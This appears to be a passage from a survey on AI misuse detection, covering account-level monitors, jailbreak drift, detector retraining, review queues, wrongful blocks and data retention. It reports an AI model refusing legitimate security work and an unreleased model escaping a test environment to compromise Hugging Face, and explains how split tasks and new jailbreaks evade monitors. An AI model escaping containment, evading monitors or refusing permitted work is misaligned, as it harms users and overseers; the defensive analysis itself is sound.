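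Ordinary questions still weakened this monitor, and the false-positive rate rose significantly with every classifier the researchers tried. This is probably because harmless prompts take up the monitor's limited storage. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmful part scores higher than a random harmless prompt 76% of the time. As a rough estimate, if a user sends 20 harmful parts and 380 harmless prompts, an average of about 91 harmless prompts will outrank each harmful part. The monitor has room for only 30 prompts, so many of the harmful parts will never be stored.

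The researchers assembled each artificial user in this test from 10 to 400 prompts, and even the harmless users ask about sensitive biology or computer security. That makes the test demanding, but an AUC of 0.86 on it doesn't measure how many ordinary customers the monitor would flag. The method also assumes that the company can trace all of a person's prompts to that person.

### Magnet: keeping track of the outputs

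Magnet, which Isak and Dressman introduced in August 2026, records what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the prompts looked. Experts first write a list of capabilities, meaning things a session can produce that could form part of something harmful. They also specify which combination of capabilities each kind of attack requires. Magnet then works in three steps:

1. For each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and answers yes or no for every capability on the list.
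2. Software merges the answers from all of the user's sessions. A capability counts as present if at least one session produced it.
3. The system flags the user when the merged list contains a large enough share of any known combination.

If *v*ⱼ is the list for session *j*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the merged list after *n* sessions is

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ,

applied separately to each capability. Suppose an attack requires capabilities A, B and C, and a user has five sessions:

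| Session | A | B | C | Merged list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | A |
| 2 | no | no | no | A |
| 3 | yes | no | no | A |
| 4 | no | no | yes | A, C |
| 5 | no | yes | no | A, B, C |

The unrelated second session changes nothing, and neither does obtaining A again in the third. If the company requires all three capabilities, it flags the user after session 5. If it requires only two, it flags the user after session 4, but it also flags anyone whose ordinary work produces A and C.

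Magnet leaves out the user's stated reasons because anyone can claim to be a student or a security tester. It also leaves out refused requests because they produce nothing. Isak and Dressman recommend tracking intent as a separate signal, which could cover refused requests. Claude's self-assessments already cover them.

### The 336-scenario test

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately. The second, called compression, selected the 20 messages across all sessions that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, then had a language model judge them together. All three used the same language model.

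| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 (1.8%) | 96.2% |
| Compression | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 (4.2%) | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 (3.6%) | 95.5% |

(The paper gives percentages, and describes the test set as balanced. These counts reproduce its percentages if exactly half of the scenarios were harmful.)

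Looking across sessions clearly helps, since both methods that do so caught at least 46 more attacks than judging each session separately did. The evidence that Magnet is better than compression is much weaker, because Magnet caught only five more attacks and raised one fewer false alarm.

Magnet raised 6 false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, a rate of 3.6%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. Suppose the hypothetical service has a million accounts and 100 of them are pursuing a harmful project. At the measured rates, Magnet would flag 75 of those and about 36,000 harmless accounts, a precision of 0.2%. The harmless scenarios include both failed attack attempts and real ChatGPT conversations, and the paper doesn't give separate false-positive rates for the two. If most of the false alarms came from failed attacks, a review team might want to see them.

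In another test, the researchers copied the messages from one session of each attack up to 25 times to see whether the copies would crowd out other evidence. Compression's recall fell from 59% to 43%, as copies took up its 20 places. Magnet's recall ranged from 62% to 73%. Copies add nothing to a merged list, so its recall should in principle have stayed the same, and the variation roughly indicates the noise in these measurements.

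The merged list never shrinks, which could become a problem for people who use a service for years. Suppose the language model wrongly records each of A, B and C in 0.1% of a harmless user's sessions, independently. The chance that all three are on the list is about 0.09% after 100 sessions and about 25% after 1,000. A company could let old entries expire, but that would also help an attacker who works slowly. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories, with little effect on any of the detectors, but this doesn't show what happens to a harmless account with a long history.

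Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down, so, like word lists and stored jailbreaks, it can miss new ones. The experiments cover just two kinds of attack and assume that each attacker uses a single user ID and does nothing to avoid the monitor.

### Connecting requests from different accounts

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups requests by their content, so it can connect related ones from different accounts. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Software then compares the embedding of the request and its context with the average embedding of each cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. This takes far less computing than comparing each request with every earlier one.

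The system keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster, without duplicates. If their combined scores reach a threshold, a language model reads the new request alongside them and decides whether to refuse it. With a threshold of 1.5, for example, four related requests that each score 0.4 would trigger this review, but one alone would not. A new request that is fairly suspicious on its own also goes to the language model. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

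The researchers split hacking exercises into parts and hid them among harmless conversations. With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81–87% of the exercises and refused 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both with a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

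That rate would stop about 147,000 harmless conversations a day on the hypothetical service. Harmful conversations were also about a hundred times as common in this test as in the service's traffic. The researchers report that clustering's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Clustering may be more useful for choosing cases to review than for refusing requests automatically.

Six people then attacked the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in separate clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory long enough to cause false alarms. The researchers revised the design to reduce both problems. They were surprised to find that the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak try many similar versions of it, sometimes from different accounts, and the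 monitor can link these versions.

Similar requests can also come from unrelated people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a company cannot link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor using only request traffic can reliably stop tasks split across those accounts while blocking few harmless requests.

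### Flagging at the right moment

A monitor that connects the parts of a divided task must also flag the task at a useful time. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues measures this on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. It includes 582 harmful tasks, each divided into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. Other transcripts mix harmless requests into harmful tasks, end in a refusal, or involve an outsider who hid instructions in material the agent reads.

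A first flag counts as timely only if it falls inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the act that completes the overall goal. In one example, an agent commits to sending a deceptive email in message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker in message 68, so a first flag at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

These are the results on divided tasks for four monitors built on Gemma 4, an open Google model, with the false-positive rate capped at 10%:

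| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The user's requests taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model call has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

(The last two columns may use different thresholds, because the researchers chose the best one for each measure.)

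The monitor that judges the agent's actions with access to the whole conversation separates harmful tasks from harmless ones very well, but fewer than half of its first flags on harmful tasks come at the right time. Judging actions also works for hidden instructions, with an AUC of 0.99. The monitor that judges the user's requests scored 0.52 on these, about the same as guessing.

The timing results may understate how well these monitors work. The monitor that judges requests often flags the user's message just before the agent commits to something harmful, and a flag even one message early gets no credit. When the researchers allowed flags up to four messages early, the share of correctly timed first flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five monitors they compared. Of the 21 early flags they examined, 20 came after something harmful in the transcript. Such flags would disrupt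 an agent if they stopped its work automatically, but they could be quite useful to someone reviewing the account.

The results are optimistic in other respects. The researchers chose the thresholds for the timing results using the test data, and when they used separate data instead, the share of correctly timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Language models also labelled the start of each harm window in the divided tasks, and two models that labelled the same 40 transcripts marked the same starting message in only 67.5% of cases.

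### What investigators find

Staff at AI companies also investigate suspicious accounts, using whatever records the company has kept. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting after they used up a quota.

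Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The studio mixed real workers with the AI personas to make the apps more convincing, and used other companies' models for other tasks. Anthropic's investigators could piece the scheme together from evidence beyond individual chats, including the developers' documentation. Checking the chats against a list of dangerous capabilities would probably have helped little, because most of the outputs were friendly messages.

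A user identity can also be misleading because one account may serve many people. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, and found that it belonged to a reseller relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Magnet would merge their outputs into one list. If one customer obtained A, another B and a third C, it would flag the account for a project that none of them was pursuing.

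## Keeping detectors current as jailbreaks change

A company trains its detectors on misuse it has already seen, but the people it wants to catch look for new jailbreaks as it blocks old ones. This kind of change over time in the data a detector receives is called drift, and it can make the detector less accurate even though nobody has altered it.

A common way of testing detectors hides how much worse they do on new jailbreaks. Developers pool their examples and split them at random into training and test sets. Variants of the same jailbreak then end up in both, so a detector can score well by recognising what it has already seen. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. With random splits, their AUC was 0.996. When Fomin tested them on a whole dataset left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912. Many of the datasets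 contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well on a random split by learning what each dataset looks like.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

Measuring drift directly requires dated examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand.

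The other 3,000 are simulated. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. Half the draws imitate novices, who copy whatever is most popular, and half imitate experienced users, who choose the jailbreaks gaining votes fastest. Most of the jailbreaks were templates with no request in them, so the researchers added a different harmful request to each.

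A small language model was fine-tuned on the first month of data. Without further training, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

To keep the detector current, they retrained it every week on its own labels:

1. The current detector labels each of the week's prompts as a jailbreak or harmless.
2. Software adds the prompts to the training set and treats those labels as correct.
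3. A new detector, trained on everything collected so far, takes over for the following week.

People labeled only the first month. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this loop cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as when every weekly label was correct.

Training each new detector on the previous detector's labels worked because these jailbreaks changed slowly. All 3,000 simulated attacks used only 74 templates, so most of one week's jailbreaks resembled those of the week before. The detector could usually label a slightly altered jailbreak correctly, and training on that example prepared the next detector for further changes.

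### When a detector's own labels mislead it

If the detector labels a new jailbreak harmless, retraining teaches its successor the same mistake. The researchers found several conditions in which this seems to have happened. The table shows miss rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
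| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month of initial data, training only a final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In the last three rows, the detector did slightly worse than it did without retraining. Those differences may be noise, since the researchers ran most of these experiments only once, but the gap between its own labels and correct ones is large. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, also removed the benefit, with a miss rate of 2.2%.

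This test could not show how much less accurate the jailbreak labels would be on real traffic, where jailbreaks are much rarer. About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the jailbreak labels are correct. On the hypothetical service, where 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the same error rates would make only about 9% of such labels correct. The next detector would then learn what a jailbreak looks like mostly from harmless conversations. A company would need people to check the flagged examples, or would need to train only on those with extremely high scores.

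The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could strengthen its errors by sending it many prompts that it wrongly passes.

### Testing a prompt by its effect

A jailbreak in a completely new style may resemble nothing in the training data, but it still has to make a model answer harmful questions. The paper's second method, called active monitoring, tests for this directly:

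1. OpenAI's moderation service checks the chatbot's response. The process continues only if the response looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt's framing from the request inside it.
3. Software puts ten other harmful questions into the same framing and sends them to a small model, Mistral 7B, which normally refuses them. Each question concerns a different type of harm.
4. The moderation service classifies the answers. If they cover at least five types of harm, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

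The system counts types of harm because the small model sometimes answers the original question instead of the new one. Ten harmful answers of the same type therefore don't show that the framing works for other requests.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. It missed 18.5% of all attempts because it ignores those that fail. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all attempts at the same false-positive rate.

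Active monitoring did better than the self-trained detector on attacks unlike those in the dataset. The researchers tested both on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak. Among the prompts that produced harmful responses, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. On the main dataset, active monitoring also caught 75% of the effective jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed. Judging by the paper's percentages, that appears to be three jailbreaks out of four, so the machine-generated attacks are much better evidence.

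Each suspicious prompt requires ten extra answers and ten extra moderation checks, plus a call to separate the framing from the request. The researchers consider this too expensive for every message. When they prepared the harmless data, the moderation service flagged Mistral's responses to about 6% of the WildChat prompts. At that rate, the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day would need to generate about 6 million test answers daily. A chatbot that refuses more reliably than Mistral would need far fewer test answers.

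The method cannot confirm a jailbreak written for one specific request, because the jailbreak's framing does not work with other questions. It also misses jailbreaks that receive a harmless response, including effective ones that someone has tested on a mild question. Very long prompts can fill the small model's memory, and gibberish can prevent the language model from finding the request. If a jailbreak makes the chatbot answer in code, the moderation service will probably not recognise the answer as harmful, so the test will not start.

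With a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring is better suited to finding possible new jailbreaks for analysts than to labelling training data automatically.

### Noticing a new kind of attack

A company can also look for changes across a stream of prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) compares the model's internal states on the last ten prompts with those produced by each known attack method. The monitor raises an alarm if the prompts don't match any single known method on three consecutive checks. It detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method.

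But the streams contained only attacks. The monitor might raise alarms constantly on ordinary traffic, because harmless messages do not resemble known attack methods either. To use it, a company would first have to separate attacks from everything else, which is hardest when the attack is new.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) start with mixed traffic and train small probes to estimate when Llama Guard 3's verdicts are wrong. They raise an alarm when likely errors become more common, then label a few hundred recent examples and retrain the probes, which can reverse the guard model's verdicts. The system accepts the update if recall and false-positive rate on fresh examples are no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the drift.

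This procedure met the standard in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, using a median of 600 labels. However, the update raised recall in only 44 of those 79, so there was often little to repair. In a separate test of the alarm, the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic before the alarm went off, and it also went off in 14 of 90 runs without drift. Such an alarm might catch a sudden surge of attacks, but it would miss a new jailbreak that appears in one conversation in 10,000.

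Repeated updates can also make the alarm less sensitive. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the latest attacks to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. In two of five sequences, a later attack then raised no alarm. All of their data was in English.

### From a few examples to a new detector

To train a detector on a new jailbreak, a company needs more than the few examples it has found, and a language model can write variants of them. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model on variants of one example per jailbreak strategy. This cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using altered versions of those strategies by a factor of more than 15.

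*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used on live traffic since April 2026. Staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, their own testing and published research. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unlike anything in the training data, which may reveal a harmful subject that the detector was never taught. A person must confirm each threat before the cycle starts, partly to stop attackers from feeding it misleading examples.

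Language models use at least 30 confirmed examples to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless ones. The system keeps all the examples that the current detector misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new detector on these and all the examples kept from earlier rounds. It releases the new detector if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because the system compares each version only with the previous one, several small losses could add up, although this did not happen in the six rounds the paper reports.

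An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Two of the threats show how differently a detector can fail:

| Threat | Original detector: caught / wrongly flagged | After the update: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% / 17.8% | 98.9% / 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% / 66.9% | 97.7% / 1.7% |

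The original detector already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless role-play. That false-positive rate comes from difficult test sets, and the paper gives no rate for ordinary customer traffic.

The cycle also improved detection of some unusual forms of text. F1 rose from 73% to 97% on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, and from 58% to 97% on requests disguised with mathematical symbols. The test sets are in Chinese and English, and none covers a full encoding such as Base64. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language, and the company's staff took over. Ming and colleagues say it failed because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages.

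A company can also update a detector without retraining it. *GuardrailAgent* searches weekly or monthly for newly published jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to a reference library. This takes less work than retraining but, like known-prompt matching, can miss attacks that nobody has published.

### Shadow deployment

A company can let a new detector score live traffic in a shadow deployment before it starts blocking, as Anthropic did with its probe-based system. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for the AI agents that serve its customers. During the shadow period, Uber finds legitimate requests that the guardrail's rules do not cover and adds them to the permitted list. It then begins blocking on a limited scale.

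Running the old and new detectors side by side also reduces labelling. Suppose that in one day the old detector flags 5,000 conversations and the new one 6,000, with 4,500 in common. Reviewers can compare the two by checking only the 2,000 conversations that just one detector flagged. If 100 of the 1,500 that only the new detector flagged are harmful, and 20 of the 500 that only the old one flagged, the new detector catches 80 more harmful conversations and flags 920 more harmless ones. The company can then decide whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms.

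This comparison cannot reveal attacks that both detectors miss. It also does not show how attackers will respond to the new blocks, because they never encounter them. If the company is responding to a new jailbreak, the jailbreak keeps working throughout the shadow period.

### When the threshold drifts

A detector may need a new threshold even if jailbreaks have not changed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. They also found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch more attacks of one type could make it catch fewer of other types, so a company has to retest each type separately after an update.

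Ordinary traffic also changes, which can raise a detector's false alarm rate. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies the detection of people who try to copy a model by sending it many queries. Thresholds meant to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks did so in 12% of later weeks, partly because those weeks included more extreme users. The paper recommends setting thresholds on whole past weeks rather than on a shuffled mix of accounts from different weeks, because shuffling removes from the data the trends and clusters that cause false alarms.

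Updating the monitored model also changes the internal states that activation probes read. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the model underneath. In 10 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, never changed by more than 0.006. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

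A company that checked only AUC would therefore have noticed nothing. It can fix the problem without new labels by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing the threshold again. In all nine tests in the first part of the study, this brought the false-positive rate back to about 1%.

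## What follows a flag: review, wrongly blocked users and privacy

A flag can lead to anything from a log entry to a report to the police. The right response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and how much a mistake would harm the user.

### Matching the response to the evidence

These are the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What a mistaken flag costs |
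|---|---|
| Log the conversation | Storage, and some privacy |
| Send it to a stronger detector | Computing, and perhaps a short delay |
| Send it to a human reviewer | The reviewer's time, and more privacy |
| Stop the response | An interruption to someone's work |
| Warn the user | Worry, and perhaps reluctance to ask legitimate questions |
| Restrict or ban the account | A tool that a person or a whole business may depend on |
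| Notify the authorities | An investigation of an innocent person |

The order is only approximate, because someone who has told a chatbot about a medical problem might rather have an answer blocked than have a stranger read the conversation.

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged case is harmful, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

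*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

Suppose a wrong block does 1 unit of harm and a correct one prevents 100. Blocking is then worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the flag is correct, is above about 1%. The block has already stopped the answer, so the case for a ban depends on the extra harm it would prevent. If a wrong ban does 500 units of harm and a correct one prevents a further 100, banning is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 83%.

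A detector's score is usually a poor substitute for *p*. If half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, a score of 99% means that the text is about 99 times as typical of the harmful examples as of the harmless ones. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so a conversation with that score has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. That chance might justify a block, but a ban needs more evidence, such as a reviewer's judgement or a pattern across the account.

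Some restrictions don't depend on evidence of intent. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers using ChatGPT even if they show no sign of violent intent. The company can also end chats that fixate on violence.

The referrals in that headline amount to about two a day. OpenAI gave no baseline, so the number doesn't show whether referrals are rising. It also doesn't show how many concerned a real threat. OpenAI's regular reports are due to start in early 2027. The law requires the company to report one kind of material, apparent child sexual abuse images, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes.

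### Reviewing 100,000 flags a day

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 flags a day on the hypothetical service. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 3,300 hours. If each reviewer spent six hours a day on flags, the company would need about 560 reviewers at work every day, including weekends. Each would see a real case about once every four hours of reading, and might start dismissing flags out of habit.

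A second detector can shorten the queue. If it kept 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, about 1,800 flags would remain, or 60 hours of review. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Real detectors miss some of the same harmful conversations and flag some of the same harmless ones, so the queue would shrink less.

The company also has to decide which flags reviewers read first. Ranking by probability alone would put a near-certain case of spam ahead of a doubtful one about a biological weapon, so the ranking should take severity into account. Grouping flags by account saves time, because a reviewer who establishes that a user is a toxicologist can clear forty similar flags at once.

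Reviewers who read flags in ranked order leave the lowest ones unread, and a random sample is the quickest way to find out what those contain. Reading 500 randomly chosen flags takes about 17 hours. If 5 are harmful, the harmful share of all flags is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%.

Random sampling is almost useless for finding what the detector missed. If the detector catches 900 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations, the other 100 are among 9.9 million unflagged ones, or about 1 in 99,000. Reviewers sampling at random would need about 3,300 hours to find one, which is as long as it takes them to read all of a day's flags. Sampling mostly from conversations that scored just below the threshold can improve the chances, but it won't reveal attacks that the detector scored as completely harmless.

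### Who gets blocked by mistake

Mistaken flags disproportionately affect some users, including speakers of languages that a detector handles poorly and people whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small profession. On the hypothetical service, Anthropic's probe-based system would refuse about 5,000 of the 10 million conversations a day. If biologists accounted for 10,000 of those conversations but received half of the refusals, the system would refuse a quarter of their conversations and about 1 in 4,000 of everyone else's.

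Anthropic's production refusal rates are averages over all traffic, so wrong refusals could still be concentrated among certain users. Its probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did, which suggests that scientists are wrongly refused disproportionately often. To measure this, a company could ask biologists or security specialists to label a sample of refused conversations from their own field, then compare the number of wrong refusals with that field's total traffic.

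Wrongful blocks are a particular problem for security staff because they work with real attack code. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) says the resulting delays burden defenders but not attackers. He writes for Cisco Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in models that refuse such work less often.

Bianco's main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The switch delayed its response, and Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to switch so quickly.

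He also argues that attackers can choose open-weight models that rarely refuse, and that these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with the leading commercial models. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

The incident shows that a refusal can come at a very bad time, but it is a single case, and Bianco gives no refusal rates. The model's own training, rather than a monitor, may also have caused the refusal. His claim about open-weight models partly weakens his complaint. If they are nearly as good as commercial models, a security team with one ready loses little when a commercial model refuses. Keeping attackers away from the best models is worth some inconvenience if the open-weight ones are much worse. His complaint is strongest for organisations that can't run a model themselves.

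Developers argue that they can release their strongest models widely only with the restrictions in place. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 but adds safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, that allow the company to share it more broadly. If that is right, removing the safeguards might leave security teams with a weaker model rather than an unrestricted one.

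### Vetted users and appeals

A company can reduce these errors by finding out who its users are. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification and tiered access among the ways to control what people can do with a model. OpenAI, for example, has a programme for vetted professionals and may invite a flagged user to apply.

Vetting is useful because the chance that a flag is correct differs between groups of users. Suppose that only 1 in 100,000 conversations among vetted security staff is harmful, but a detector wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones because they contain attack code. Even if it catches 90% of the harmful conversations, fewer than 1 in 5,000 flags will be correct. Blocking these users at the normal threshold would stop a lot of legitimate work and almost no misuse.

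Relaxing filters for vetted users makes their accounts more attractive to thieves, so a company that does this has more reason to watch those accounts for sudden changes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Vetting may also exclude students and independent researchers, who can't easily prove a professional need.

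Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. They work best when the user knows about the flag and can show what the conversation was for, so they do little for someone who hasn't been told that the company is watching their account more closely. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how often the company is wrong, because many innocent users won't bother to appeal and some appeals come from guilty users.

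### Why account-level detection needs stored conversations

Many businesses want their AI provider to keep none of their data. Under zero data retention, software checks each request as it arrives, and the provider then discards the prompt and response. An account-level detector therefore has no earlier prompts or responses to compare.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need its approval to have their content excluded. Anthropic went further on 9 June 2026, when it began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for organisations that previously had none. It justifies this by citing attackers who try hundreds of versions of one prompt, and espionage and extortion campaigns that its classifiers can detect only by comparing many requests.

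Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. A 30-day limit restricts what the detector can find, since an attacker's requests are never in storage together if they are sent more than 30 days apart.

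Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have to follow strict rules about who may see certain records. If another company stores their sensitive data, they may also have to change contracts and notify their own customers.

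A provider could keep less than the full text. Isak and Dressman's Magnet, for example, needs only a list of yes-or-no answers about what each session produced. Such a list reveals much less than a transcript, but a reviewer can't use it to check whether the answers were right, and a better detector can't use it to reassess the conversation later. People disagree over what to keep and who should hold it, but as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

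### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer is to leave the records with the customer. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers, and opened a public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how the beta works:

1. **Storage.** Prompts and responses go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. The customer controls access and keeps the access logs. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider retains a copy.
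2. **Analysis.** Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, for stolen credentials, and for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions.
3. **Alert.** If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects it and investigates using the stored conversations.

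Anthropic's staff and the cloud provider's staff can't review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service managed by Google, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays within that provider's systems. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a business has to choose all three to get the full arrangement.

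The design suits cases where the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's credentials, or an employee misuses the bank's account, the bank has good reason to act on the alert. The design works much less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The studio that used Claude to run deceptive dating apps, for instance, would have received the alerts about its own scheme. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should exclude many such customers. Its September announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic also learns the type or number of alerts, or what it does if a customer ignores them.

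The arrangement also makes it harder to keep detectors up to date. If a new jailbreak appears in one customer's traffic, Anthropic can't use that conversation to train its classifiers, so other customers may remain vulnerable to it.

Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. It therefore went without stored records for them, at least temporarily, though it had described such records as necessary in June. It may have judged that these customers were unlikely to misuse the models, or that the commercial cost of the retention rule was high.

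Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that their own staff must now review the alerts. If a bank's employees held 200,000 conversations a day and the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of them, the bank would receive about 100 false alerts a day, which would take a little over three hours to review at two minutes each. If the system wrongly flagged 1%, the bank would receive 2,000 a day and need about 67 hours to review them. The bank's reviewers know its business better than Anthropic's would, but they see only the bank's alerts and may have little experience of real attacks.

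### How OpenAI's system differs

OpenAI previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It too can leave the content in storage that the customer controls, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff don't see the content even after a flag. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations.

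This lets OpenAI respond when the customer itself misuses the model. But OpenAI may also restrict an account based on an alert that none of its staff can check against the conversation. An innocent customer would then have to either disclose confidential material to clear its name or accept the restriction.

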